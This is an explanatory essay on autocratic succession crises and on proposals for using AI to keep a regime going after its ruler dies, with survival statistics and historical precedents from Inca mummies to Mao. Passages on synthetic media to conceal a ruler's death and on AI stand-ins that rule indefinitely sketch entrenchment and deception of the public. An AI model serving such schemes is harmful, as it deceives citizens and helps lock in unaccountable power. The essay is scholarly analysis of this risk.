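# Succession crises and the use of AI to keep a regime going after its ruler dies

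## Why a ruler's death threatens a regime and how AI might change that

A succession crisis is a struggle over who will govern, or over what the government will do, after a ruler dies or leaves office. Monarchies, military dictatorships and one-party states have all gone through them. Democracies mostly avoid them, because an election or a constitution settles who comes next and the losers accept the result. In an autocracy, the people around a dead leader have to settle the matter among themselves, and sometimes they cannot. The *succession problem* is the danger that, when a ruler dies or leaves, rivals will fight over power or the winner will reverse the old policies. Since the 2000s, a few writers on long-term risks have asked whether technology could remove that danger, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now the technology they discuss most. AI might help a regime hide a ruler's death,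 issue decisions in the dead ruler's name, or speed up medical research enough that the ruler does not die.

### Losing a leader, a regime or a policy

A *regime* is the ruling group and the rules by which it chooses leaders and policy. It can outlive any one leader. The political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz used a similar definition in *New Data Set* (2014) to catalogue 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010.

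When a ruler dies, a regime may lose nothing more than its leader. When Ayatollah Khomeini died in 1989, Ali Khamenei became Iran's supreme leader, and the rules about who could rise to the top stayed the same. In other cases the whole regime collapses. Guinea's first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died after a heart attack in 1984. The army seized power before anyone could finalise a succession plan, disbanded the ruling party, dissolved the legislature and abolished the constitution. The political scientist Anne Meng writes in *Constraining Dictatorship* that "the regime died with its leader". Sometimes the regime survives but changes course. After Stalin's death in 1953 the Communist Party went on ruling the Soviet Union, but Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the forced labourers.

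Geddes and colleagues calculate that counting every change of leader as a change of regime would understate the stability of autocracies by about half. More than half of the regime breakdowns in their data led from one autocracy to another, as in Guinea, rather than to democracy.

Whether a succession has gone well also depends on who is judging. A ruler who wants his programme to outlast him would call Khrushchev's turn away from Stalin's policies a failure, but officials who mainly wanted to keep their posts and stop fearing the secret police might not. An AI system that carried on a dead ruler's policies would fulfil the ruler's wishes but could easily go against the officials' wishes.

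*Death in office* means death from natural causes while still ruling. This excludes the 1981 assassination of Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, although power then passed quickly to Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, much like what happened in Iran.

### Why autocracies find succession hard

No court can make the people who outlive an autocrat follow his instructions, the way it can make heirs follow a private person's will. While he lives, people carry out his orders because he can promote, enrich, dismiss or jail them. Once he dies he can do none of this, so his instructions hold only if the living find it in their interest to follow them.

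The people who matter most when a ruler dies are the *ruling coalition*, the officers, officials, relatives and financiers whose support kept him in power. He gave them their posts and contracts, and often protected them from prosecution. His successor will have his own friends to reward, and cannot bind himself to keep the old ruler's promises once he is secure. A general who expects to lose his command therefore has a reason to act before the new leader settles in, and his colleagues, who know this, have a reason to act before he does. Most of them would probably accept any of several successors to avoid a fight, but they have to agree on one quickly, without the ruler who used to settle their disputes.

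Meng's comparison of Guinea with Tanzania shows what can make succession easier. After independence, both countries had a single ruling party, a legislature and regular elections. But Tanzania adopted a constitution that limits presidents to two terms and makes the vice-president successor if the president dies, and its presidents seldom replaced their vice-presidents. Guinea's constitution set out no clear succession procedure. Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister vacant for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted under three years on average. Nobody in Guinea had both a recognised claim and a following. The comparison is imperfect because Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's founding president, retired in 1985 and did not die in office. Tanzania's succession rule was applied after a death in office in March 2021, when President John Magufuli died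 and Vice-President Samia Suluhu Hassan took the oath two days later.

Naming an heir reassures a ruler's supporters but creates a rival with a reason to hurry the succession, which is known as the *crown prince problem*. An heir with enough standing to hold the coalition together after the ruler's death also has enough to replace him before it. In Meng's account, a deputy constrains a leader only because the elite could rally around the deputy if the leader broke his promises. Many rulers prefer to have no such person. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2015) on Vladimir Putin's circle notes how quickly Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung got rid of their rivals, and argues that where a ruler leaves only a faceless successor, the regime "softens or decays".

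The difficulty is presumably worst in a *personalist regime*, an autocracy in which one person, rather than a party, army or royal house, controls appointments and policy. In a later book chapter, *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz report that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a regime crisis if he had concentrated great power in his own hands.

### Caplan's argument that succession limits totalitarian rule

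The economist Bryan Caplan brought the succession problem into the literature on long-term risk. He posted the main passages of his argument on the blog Econlib in 2005 and published it in full as "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter is about totalitarian regimes, which try to remake how people think and behave and use terror on a huge scale to do it.

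The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, but Caplan thinks their own design was mostly not what doomed them. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and both were very secure even while their policies were starving millions. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, so hardship cannot have forced it. The leadership had changed, and Khrushchev, then Deng Xiaoping in China and finally Mikhail Gorbachev were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain the old system.

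Caplan attributes this unwillingness mainly to the example of freer countries, where people were clearly richer and happier. Senior officials travelled and saw this at first hand. He argues that "succession is the key to longevity", and a regime can raise a few generations of more reliable heirs by closing its borders. But it then stops learning from the rest of the world, falls behind, and may become too weak to defend itself.

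Caplan concludes from this that the technology to fear is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". Better surveillance, as in Orwell's *1984*, would do little to prolong such a regime, because these regimes already kept their populations in check. The threat was the secret sceptic inside the party who might one day get the top job. He lists brain scans that could expose sceptics, drugs that make people docile, genetic screening or engineering, and life extension, which would keep the top job from falling vacant. He thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao, kept in peak condition, would still be in power. He does not list an AI that rules in a dead leader's name, and mentions AI only in a footnote, as a possible route to world government, which he doubts.

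Caplan acknowledges that the argument rests on very few cases; he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. He also limits the argument to totalitarian rule. Ordinary authoritarian regimes, which want obedience but do not try to remake human nature, have been durable, and he thinks they face only a much weaker version of the dilemma. Most living autocrats run ordinary authoritarian regimes, so the argument does not apply to them without further evidence.

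Historians also dispute the two central cases, the successions to Stalin and Mao. In *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023), the political scientist Joseph Torigian agrees that both produced more reform-minded leaders but rejects the conventional account of how those leaders won. His book on the two struggles, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, explains the outcomes largely by the factors in its title. If Khrushchev and Deng won for such reasons, reform depended heavily on who happened to prevail. That makes succession look more dangerous to a dead ruler's programme, since even a party of loyal believers could not be sure what the winner would do. But it weakens the claim that contact with the free world undermined his programme.

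Caplan has since offered a different mechanism. In a book-club commentary on Orwell's "Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism", he calls China "amazingly lucky" to have got Deng and argues that later generations of dictators are usually milder because stable regimes attract cautious careerists, who far outnumber the true believers after two generations. This would happen even in a country with no foreign neighbours to envy. If he is right, closing the borders would not stop later leaders from becoming milder, and a regime determined to stay the same would have even more reason to want a leader who never needs replacing.

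Caplan also estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 or more. He would raise the figure to 10% if genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, under extensive government regulation, and to 25% if the number of countries fell to one. If the number of countries did not fall, he would lower it to 0.1%. He presents these figures as guesses, but they imply that the existence of rival states affects the risk far more than a technology for picking loyal heirs would, and every actual regime has rival states.

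### Minds in storage

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman extended the argument to AI in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on Forethought's site. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, but they say much less about whether anyone would build them.

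"AGI and Lock-In" lists ageing and death as one of four historical sources of instability in states, alongside foreign intervention, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. A new leader may see things differently from the last, though the paper leaves open how much this matters. Against Caplan, it cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would gain only about four years in power if ageing disappeared. It argues that the problem could go away in any case, because medicine might end ageing, perhaps through research done by AGI, and because AGI systems do not age. Accidents or assassins could not easily destroy an AGI system with copies in many places.

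Their most distinctive proposal is a way for institutions to consult their founders after the founders die. Writing lets people influence later generations, but it doesn't preserve enough to show what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. *Whole-brain emulation*, which is not yet possible for humans, would simulate a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce that person's thought and behaviour, so a later government could put new questions to the emulated person. Without it, the three authors suggest, an AGI could spend a long time working through edge cases with the founders while they are alive, and could also use a large store of data about them to predict what they would have said.

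Error-correcting codes and spare copies can reduce the risk of data corruption to almost nothing, but it is harder to stop a mind from changing as it learns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that for a hard decision the institution start up an unchanged copy, tell it only what it needs to know, take its judgement, and start again from the original next time. They recognise that the briefing could sway the answer, so they suggest briefing several copies in different ways, letting some advise on how to inform the others, and then having them all discuss the question.

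In a succession, somebody still has to start the copies, choose the questions and supply the facts, and that person may want a particular answer. Even if the answer is faithful, people may not carry it out. The report addresses disloyal generals separately, arguing that a regime would be safe from coups by its own essential supporters if AGI systems that reliably pursued its goals had taken over those supporters' jobs. Its strongest claim, about stability over millions of years, assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set the institution up, a condition that a single dictator with restless officers and hostile neighbours is far from meeting.

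*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI could solve the succession problem either by extending a dictator's life or by following his instructions to keep pursuing his goals after he dies, with full control of the military, surveillance and cybersecurity. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism by any path at below 1%.

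### The three routes and the order in which to test them

The least ambitious use of AI is to conceal the ruler's death. The inner circle could use *synthetic media*, meaning images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, to make it appear that the ruler is still giving speeches. This might give them time to agree on a successor before rivals, crowds or foreign governments react. It would not settle who decides, and the insiders who know of the death would still have to keep it secret and reach an agreement.

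An *AI stand-in* is any AI system that issues decisions in the name of a dead or incapacitated ruler. It need not be secret. The version closest to current technology is a *persona model*, a language model trained on or prompted with a person's records to answer as that person would. A whole-brain emulation would be the most faithful version. Either would have a *custodian*, someone who controls access to the system, its inputs, its updates or its published words, and who might be the real successor.

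Extending a ruler's life would avoid the succession rather than manage it. This hope depends on *transformative AI*, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, including scientific research, and so change society rapidly. If such AI sped up medical progress enough, a ruler's yearly *hazard* of death, the chance that someone alive at the start of a year dies during it, might stop rising with age. He could still be overthrown, and his coalition might become less patient with him if its members no longer expected to outlive him.

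The first question in assessing these three remedies is how often a ruler's death brings down a regime, because that limits how much any of them could help. Concealing the death comes next, since the tools for it already exist. Assessing an AI stand-in takes more steps, starting with whether the system would decide as the ruler would have, then whether officers and officials would obey it, and then who controls it. If they would not obey it, the scheme would fail however good the imitation. Extending the ruler's life comes last, because it depends on medical advances that nobody has yet made and, for a ruler who is already old, on their arriving in time.

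There is serious evidence against the claim that succession is a leading cause of autocratic collapse, though the literature on AI and dictatorship tends to take the size of the problem for granted. Meng counts 44% of autocratic leadership transitions from 1946 to 2008 as not peaceful, but that figure includes coups against living rulers. For deaths in office alone, Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor found the regime still in place through the following year in 87% of 79 cases, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Frantz attributes this to the elites such rulers leave behind, who are "highly motivated to get on with business as usual". The claim also confuses how many deaths in office lead to collapse with how many collapses began with a death. The second number could be small even if each death were very dangerous, because many autocrats lose power while still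 alive.

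## Estimating how often a ruler's death brings down the regime

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, based their 87% survival rate on 79 deaths in office between 1946 and 2012. They also checked which regimes were still in place after five years, and compared the results with those for autocrats who left by coup, revolt, term limit or any other route. The two authors set out their main results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

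| | After a death in office | After any other exit |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| New dictatorship, where the regime fell | 70% | 54% |
| Ruler's average time in office | 16 years | 7 years |

Mass protests were also much rarer after a death. Uzbekistan is a typical case. Islam Karimov had ruled since independence in 1991 when he died in September 2016. The constitution required the chairman of the Senate to take over, but power went to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and two months later the political system was still intact.

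A higher survival figure, 92%, comes from an earlier article, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2015), *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, which gives the period as 1946 to 2014. The number of deaths is again 79, which is odd because one example, Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, died in 2013 and would not belong in a list ending in 2012. The article also does not specify how long a regime had to last to count as surviving. A count that stopped once a successor was in office would be higher than one that waited a year.

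The 2016 figures are better because they are more recent and have stated time windows. *'A very grim portrait'*, Lyutova's interview with Frantz for the Russian news outlet Meduza, still gave 87% and the 2012 end date some years later. The difference is small, at about six collapses versus ten.

A forecast based on only ten collapses is imprecise. If the 79 deaths are treated as a random sample, the 95% range for the chance that a regime fails by the following year is roughly 7% to 22%, which includes the 2015 figure.

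### Why the survivors were likely to survive

Comparing a ruler's death with other exits makes it look safer than it is. People who launch a coup or a revolution are often trying to bring down the regime, so regimes often fail to survive one. There is also a *selection effect*, because deaths in office happen mostly in regimes whose ruling coalitions have already held together. Rulers who died in office had lasted 16 years on average, so anyone in the coalition who wanted to break with them had had plenty of time to do it.

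Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe is an example of this selection. In 2016 Good Authority published the two authors' warning that Zimbabwe faced an elevated risk of instability if Mugabe, then 92, died in office. The army removed him the next year, when he seemed to be preparing his wife Grace to succeed him, so he is not counted among the deaths in office.

A fairer test would compare these regimes with themselves in years when the ruler did not die. The published figures allow a rough version of this comparison. They show 87% of the regimes intact after one year and 76% after five, so an average of about 3.3% of the remaining regimes fell in each of the years between. In the first year 13% fell, which is about ten percentage points more. A ruler's death therefore seems to put even a solid regime at greater risk for a year or so, after which the danger mostly passes.

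The 13% may be too low for a regime that is already in trouble, such as one whose ruler dies of a heart attack when his generals are about to desert him. The data include few such cases because the generals usually act first.

### Rulers who have lasted twenty years

*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 123 autocratic regimes and 181 leaders in power between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Among rulers who had lasted twenty years or more, death in office was the most common exit, at 31%. Revolts removed another 24% and coups 10%. The share who died in office was 40% among personalist rulers and 50% among personalist rulers aged 65 or over.

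In the year after one of these twenty-year rulers left power for any reason, the same regime was in power in 45% of cases. A new autocracy had replaced it in 31% and a democracy in 24%. The 45% is far below the 87% in the earlier study, but most of these rulers did not die in office, and revolts and civil wars lower the average. Among personalist rulers who were 65 or over when they left, a democracy followed in 8% of cases.

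An ageing personalist ruler perhaps has the most reason to be interested in an AI stand-in. On this evidence, he is more likely to die in office than to leave in any other way, and the regime usually survives his death. Frantz told Lyutova that even personalist regimes outlive their leader about 80% of the time, because insiders would probably lose their jobs under the next regime if they failed to agree on a successor.

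### The regimes that do fall

In the 2016 study, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships, those without a strong party or military, collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of institutionalised ones. Recent protests or coups also raised the risk. Guinea had most of these risk factors. Its regime had already fallen once, after Touré's death in 1984. Lansana Conté then took power, and his forces fired on protesters in 2007. When he died in December 2008, officers announced a coup within hours.

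Personal rule does not always leave a regime this exposed. As Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out in their 2015 article, Hafez al-Assad in Syria and Meles Zenawi in Ethiopia both held highly personal power, but each left behind a ruling party that could manage the handover. Ivory Coast is harder to classify. After President Félix Houphouët-Boigny died in 1993, politicians competing to succeed him stirred up nationalism that helped cause a civil war nine years later, too late to appear in a five-year count.

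Hereditary regimes have the best record of surviving a ruler's death. Political Violence at Glance's *The King Is Dead Long Live the King* (2015) covers 154 leaders who died in office between 1875 and 2004, 12 of them in countries with hereditary succession. None of the 12 deaths led to civil war or a break in the regime that year or shortly afterwards. A settled rule for naming the heir may be the reason, but with only 12 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Monarchies are also stable to begin with. Geddes and colleagues estimate that about 2% of them fail each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes.

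### Why a slow death may be more dangerous than a sudden one

A ruler whose supporters know he is dying may lose power before the illness kills him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, explain this with a model of what a supporter expects to gain by staying loyal. A new leader usually reshuffles the coalition, so a supporter has only some modest chance, *c*, of keeping his place under one. An established ruler has already done his reshuffling, and a supporter who has survived it is fairly safe for as long as the ruler lives. If *h* is the chance that the ruler lives through the next period, a loyal supporter keeps his place with probability

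*h* + (1 − *h*)*c*

because if the ruler dies, the supporter has to take his chances with a new leader anyway. If he deserts to a challenger who wins, his chance is just *c*. The difference, *h*(1 − *c*), is the advantage of loyalty, and it shrinks in proportion to the ruler's chance of living. Take an illustrative *c* of 0.2. Under a healthy ruler with *h* at 0.98 the advantage is 0.78, and under a dying one with *h* at 0.3 it is 0.24. The ruler can offset the loss by paying his supporters more now, or he can keep the illness secret, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith consider the best way to deal with it.

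They tested the model on 1,473 leaders, from both democracies and autocracies, by working out what each died of and how close to death he had been while in office. In the year of death, a leader with a chronic disease such as cancer was nearly four times as likely as a healthy one to lose office to domestic opponents. For leaders who died of other natural causes, the risk was about 2.5 times as high. Bad government by sick leaders does not seem to explain this, because economic growth was about two percentage points higher in the year a chronically ill leader died. That fits the idea that such leaders spend more to keep their supporters.

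There is good evidence that illness endangers a leader, but much weaker evidence that a visible illness is worse than a sudden one, because the gap between the two estimates is smaller than its margin of error. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked only at coups, revolts and other irregular removals, chronic and non-chronic conditions had almost the same estimated effect, and neither quite reached statistical significance. They also could not observe what supporters knew at the time, and they measured whether a living leader lost office, not whether the regime fell.

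Old age can protect a ruler from some opponents. *Alternation through Death* (2018), a study of 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, found that violent rebellion became less likely as autocrats grew older. Its explanation is that opponents would rather wait for an old ruler to die than fight him. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that being ten years older raises a ruler's risk of irregular removal by about 60%. These findings can both be true if the rebels are outsiders, who lose little by waiting, and the people plotting to remove the ruler are insiders, who expect the next leader to drop them.

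A rough calculation, with an invented starting figure, suggests how much the wait for a sick ruler's death might add to a regime's risk of falling. Suppose a healthy ruler has a 5% chance of being removed in a given year. In the last year of a chronic illness, that chance would rise by about 15 points, to nearly 20%. Regimes fell by the following year in 57% of cases where the ruler left office other than by dying, so the illness would add about eight or nine points to the regime's risk. That is not far below the 13% risk that follows a ruler's death.

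### What a death adds to the yearly risk

To compare a ruler's mortality with the other dangers a regime faces, we can multiply the chance that he dies in a given year by the chance that the regime then fails. If, for illustration, those chances are 4% and 13%, his mortality adds about half a percentage point (0.52%) to the regime's yearly risk. The table gives the result for other cases, including an illustrative 10% chance of death for a very old or sick ruler.

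| Yearly chance of death (illustrative) | Institutionalised regime (6% fail) | All autocracies (13% fail) | Highly personalised regime (22% fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |

The 280 regimes in the data that Geddes and colleagues assembled add up to 4,587 years of autocratic rule in individual countries. In 2010, 54 of the regimes were still in power, so about 226 had ended, an overall rate of 4.9% a year. Half a percentage point is roughly a tenth of that rate.

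In practice the share has been lower still, because most autocrats lose power before they can die in it. Rulers died naturally in office 79 times in 4,587 regime-years, or 1.7% a year, and 13% of those deaths were followed by a breakdown by the next year, a rate of only 0.2% a year. That is about ten of some 226 breakdowns, or between 4% and 5%, though the match is approximate because the count of deaths runs two years longer. Attributing to the death every breakdown within five years would raise the total to 19, or about 8%. That would overstate the effect of the deaths, because 24% of the regimes that lost a ruler fell within five years, and an average autocracy, with a 4.9% chance of falling each year, has a 22% chance of falling in any five.

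The 4.9% depends on what counts as the end of a regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, use a lower threshold and count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods. In Iran, for instance, Geddes and colleagues treat 1925 to 1979 as a single monarchy, while Djuve and colleagues count breaks at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. A lower threshold would raise the overall rate, but probably also the number of regimes that seem to have ended with a death, so the ratio between the two might not change much.

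A more serious problem is that fights over the succession can start while the ruler is alive. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that many observers trace the elite unrest behind Hosni Mubarak's fall in 2011 to his plan for his son Gamal to succeed him. Neither Egypt's revolution nor the coup against Mugabe counts as a death in office. The share of breakdowns to which a succession problem contributed must be larger than 5%, though it is hard to say by how much.

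### Regimes that survive and change course

By the measures used so far, the successions to Stalin and Mao were both successes because the Communist parties stayed in power, although neither ruler would have been pleased with the result.

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within about a month his successors had announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and had dropped the case against a group of doctors, most of them Jewish, whom Stalin had accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. In July the Korean War ended in an armistice. Khrushchev denounced Stalin before a closed session of the party congress in February 1956. Throughout this period the leaders were fighting each other. They arrested Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, in the summer of 1953 and had him shot in December, and in February 1955 they forced out the premier, Georgy Malenkov. Kendall-Taylor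 and Frantz describe a cycle in which Leonid Brezhnev reversed Khrushchev's liberalisation and Gorbachev later liberalised again.

China changed more slowly and went further. Mao died on 9 September 1976, and within a month his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies. Hua tried to hold the party to Mao's line, and in early 1977 the official press promised to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. This formula, known as the "two whatevers", lasted less than two years. By December 1978 Deng Xiaoping had become more powerful than Hua, and the party replaced class struggle with economic modernisation as its main task. Over the next few years it broke up the collective farms. In 1981 it formally blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution, while still honouring him as a founder.

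The "two whatevers" policy came close to government by a dead man. Mao had left volumes of instructions, and Hua Guofeng, who was now in charge, owed his position to him. But Mao could no longer punish anyone who ignored him, and Deng, whom he had purged twice, did not want to keep obeying him.

These are the two most famous examples and may not be typical, but the broader evidence supports the same conclusion less strongly. In the 2022 study, which covered every kind of exit, repression tended to ease in the five years after an autocrat left, most of all after personalist rulers who had lasted twenty years. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that this may be partly a return to normal, because repression rises late in long reigns and had risen most under the rulers who went on to die in office. Economic research gives some independent support. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, Benjamin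 Jones and Benjamin Olken treated leaders' deaths as random events and found that a country's growth rate depends significantly on who leads it.

Other successions brought little change, or change for the worse. Bashar al-Assad began releasing political prisoners and loosening controls on the press after his father died in 2000, until powerful figures from the old regime blocked him. Kim Jong Un carried out extensive purges after inheriting power in North Korea. Frantz told Lyutova that if Putin died in office, his successor would very probably continue the war in Ukraine. Policy reversals are also harder to count than collapses, because someone has to decide which policies mattered. They are probably more common than the fall of a regime after a natural death, but no estimate of their frequency could be as reliable as the 13% figure.

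### What an AI remedy could be worth

If AI could somehow make a ruler's death politically harmless, the average autocracy of the past would have gained about 0.2 percentage points of yearly safety, against a total risk of 4.9%. A very old ruler of a highly personalised regime might gain around two points. Even these figures are generous, since some of the regimes that fell after a death would have fallen that year anyway. Revolts, lost elections, invasions and most coups would remain as likely as before. (Abolishing ageing would leave a ruler exposed to them for longer.)

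An AI stand-in could also do harm, because it would replace an ordinary succession, which usually works. Insiders would do better to choose one of themselves if the stand-in had more than a 13% chance of bringing down the regime by the following year. The threshold is about 22% in a highly personalised regime and 6% in an institutionalised one. A well-organised ruling party would therefore benefit only if the system were extremely reliable.

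An AI stand-in may help a regime more before the ruler dies than after, because that is when supporters begin to look for a new patron. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, supporters desert a dying ruler because they expect his successor to drop them. If they believed that the AI would keep them in their posts, they would have much less reason to leave when he fell ill. But they would have to believe this while he was still alive, before anyone had seen the system govern.

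A ruler who cares more about his policies than his party could value an AI stand-in far more than these percentages suggest, since Stalin's and Mao's regimes outlived their policies. But he would have to rely on his own officials to keep the system running, and Beria, Malenkov and Khrushchev, all members of Stalin's inner circle, began dismantling his policies within weeks of his death.

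## How dead founders kept authority before AI

Stalin left no working arrangement for governing after his death. Other founders did, or their heirs made one for them, and these arrangements are the closest thing to a trial of rule by an AI stand-in. In each, a body, a book or a doctrine carried the founder's wishes, and somebody living had to apply them to situations the founder had never considered. The six cases here are famous, not a random sample, so they are better evidence of how such arrangements work than of how often they succeed.

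### The Inca mummies

The Incas, who ruled much of the Andes in the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries, went furthest in treating dead rulers as if they were alive. When an emperor died, his successor inherited the throne, the army and the power to tax, but the dead man kept his palaces, country estates and servants. The archaeologists Geoffrey Conrad and Arthur Demarest named this practice *split inheritance* in 1984. The dead emperor's other descendants formed a kin group, or *panaca*, which looked after his mummy and lived off his property. The new emperor left the group he was born into, founded his own and had to build a new estate.

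Attendants fed the mummies, carried them to ceremonies in Cusco and answered questions on their behalf. Pedro Pizarro, a young relative of the conquistador Francisco Pizarro, described one consultation in his memoir of the conquest. An Inca captain wanted to marry a woman from a dead ruler's household, and Pedro went along to support the request, expecting to meet a living lord. He found a wrapped body with a man and a woman sitting beside it. The two attendants looked at the body, then at each other, and told him their lord agreed.

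Unlike a book, a dead Inca ruler could answer new questions. But the answers came from his panaca, the people who lived on his estate. The Incas had no writing, so nobody could check an answer against anything he had written. The only way to change the ruler's wishes was to get his spokesmen to report different ones. The system lasted because each panaca stood to lose land and labour if people stopped believing in it.

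It also kept much wealth out of the living emperor's hands. Conrad and Demarest argued that this drove each new emperor to conquer more territory, but other specialists disagree. According to Pizarro, the emperor Huascar threatened to bury the mummies and seize their property because the dead had the best of everything in his kingdom. Huascar was soon at war with his half-brother Atahualpa, and the threat probably cost him support among Cusco's nobles. Atahualpa's generals burned the mummy of Topa Inca, whose panaca had sided with Huascar, and killed many of the panaca's members. The Spanish conquest of the 1530s broke the panacas' power, and a colonial official confiscated the surviving mummies in 1559.

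### Two rulebooks that nobody could amend

Zhu Yuanzhang, the Hongwu emperor, founded China's Ming dynasty in 1368 and tried to bind his descendants with a book of rules. He wrote a first version in 1373 and published the final one, the *Ancestral Injunctions*, in 1395. Its thirteen sections covered law, national policy, ritual, guards, building works and the women of the palace. In the preface he told his descendants not to change a single word. He had abolished the office of chancellor in 1380, after executing the last man to hold it, and he prescribed death for any official who proposed bringing it back.

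Hongwu died in June 1398. His grandson and successor, the Jianwen emperor, began stripping Hongwu's sons of their princedoms, and in 1399 one of them, Zhu Di, rebelled. Zhu Di cited the *Injunctions*, which allowed princes to lead troops against wicked ministers at court. Hongwu had made this conditional on a secret summons from the emperor, and Jianwen had issued none. Zhu Di captured the capital in 1402 and took the throne as the Yongle emperor. Four years later he invaded Annam, in what is now Vietnam, although his father had listed it among the countries the dynasty should never attack.

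Later emperors got round the ban on chancellors without repealing it. They relied on grand secretaries, who had started out giving advice and drafting documents, and by the 1570s the senior grand secretary, Zhang Juzheng, was more or less running the government.

The rules also had gaps. When the Zhengde emperor died in 1521, he had no son and no surviving brother. Hongwu had provided for a younger brother to succeed, and the chief grand secretary, Yang Tinghe, stretched this rule to cover a cousin. In effect, an official chose the emperor by interpreting the founder's rule. The cousin spent years quarrelling with his officials over whether he had to treat Zhengde's father as his own, and in 1524 he ordered guards to beat well over a hundred protesters, more than a dozen of whom died. The *Injunctions* remained in force, at least on paper, until the dynasty fell in 1644.

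Mary Baker Eddy, the American founder of Christian Science, a religion known for preferring prayer to medicine, wrote church rules that required her own consent. Her *Church Manual*, which serves as a constitution for the Mother Church in Boston, came out in 1895, and she revised it dozens of times. The 89th and last edition dates from 1910, the year she died. Under one by-law, nobody may adopt, amend or annul a by-law without her written consent. Others required her approval to fill various posts, including vacancies on the church's five-member board of directors.

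Read literally, these clauses meant that the board could never replace a member after Eddy died, so the central church would eventually have no one to run it. Some dissident Christian Scientists have argued that she intended this. The directors held that a condition nobody could still meet did not bind them. They continued to fill posts without her approval and did not change the wording of the by-laws.

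Within a decade of Mary Baker Eddy's death, the directors of her church and the trustees of its publishing society were in court over what she had wanted. Eddy had set up the Christian Science Publishing Society in 1898 under a deed of trust, to promote the religion "as taught by me". The deed allowed a body called the First Members, acting together with the directors, to remove a trustee. The First Members no longer existed by 1919, when the directors tried to remove a trustee on their own. The trustees relied on Eddy's deed and the directors on her *Manual*. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts decided for the directors in 1921.

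The directors also judge what counts as Eddy's teaching. Successive boards refused to publish *The Destiny of The Mother Church*, by the Christian Scientist Bliss Knapp, which presented Eddy as the fulfilment of biblical prophecy and equated her with Jesus, a comparison she had considered blasphemous. The board published it in 1991. Critics suspected that the board acted for money, because the church had lost several hundred million dollars on a television venture and stood to receive a large bequest if it published the book.

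Even so, Eddy's arrangement has held up better than the others. The church still operates under the 1910 *Manual*, with about 1,750 congregations. It had some advantages over a state. Members who disagreed could leave, nobody commanded an army, and disputes between leaders could go to an outside court that both sides would obey, which an autocrat's heirs do not have.

### Quoting Lenin and Mao

Lenin left advice about his succession in notes he dictated in December 1922 and January 1923, later known as his Testament. He assessed the leading Bolsheviks and urged his comrades to remove Stalin as general secretary. He died on 21 January 1924. Party leaders let delegates to that May's congress hear the notes, but they kept Stalin in the post and did not publish the notes. Most Soviet citizens could not read them until 1956.

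Meanwhile the party was building a cult around Lenin. It embalmed his body and displayed it in Red Square, although his widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, had publicly asked for no monuments. A Lenin Institute gathered his papers. In 1924 Stalin gave trainee activists nine lectures on what Lenin had stood for, published as *Foundations of Leninism*. He was then allied with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, and all four men quoted Lenin against one another over the next few years. Each could find passages to support him, since Lenin had written prolifically for three decades and had changed his mind about much of it. Stalin, who controlled party appointments, won the struggle, and his reading of Lenin became the official one.

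No one could formally amend Lenin's writings, but Soviet leaders did not need to, because they could claim his authority for very different policies. Stalin did so for collectivising the farms, Khrushchev for denouncing Stalin, and Gorbachev for bringing back private enterprise. At a party congress in October 1961, an old Bolshevik, Dora Lazurkina, told the delegates that she had consulted Lenin and that he disliked lying next to Stalin, whose body had shared the mausoleum since 1953. Khrushchev already wanted Stalin out, and Stalin's body was removed within about a day. Lenin's body is still on display, but Leninism lost its official standing when the Soviet Communist Party fell from power in 1991.

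In China, Hua Guofeng based his claim to succeed Mao partly on a six-character note, usually translated as "With you in charge, I'm at ease". Mao, who by then had difficulty speaking, reportedly wrote it for him on 30 April 1976. Historians have debated whether the note is authentic, and even if it is, Mao may have been referring only to the business the two men had been discussing.

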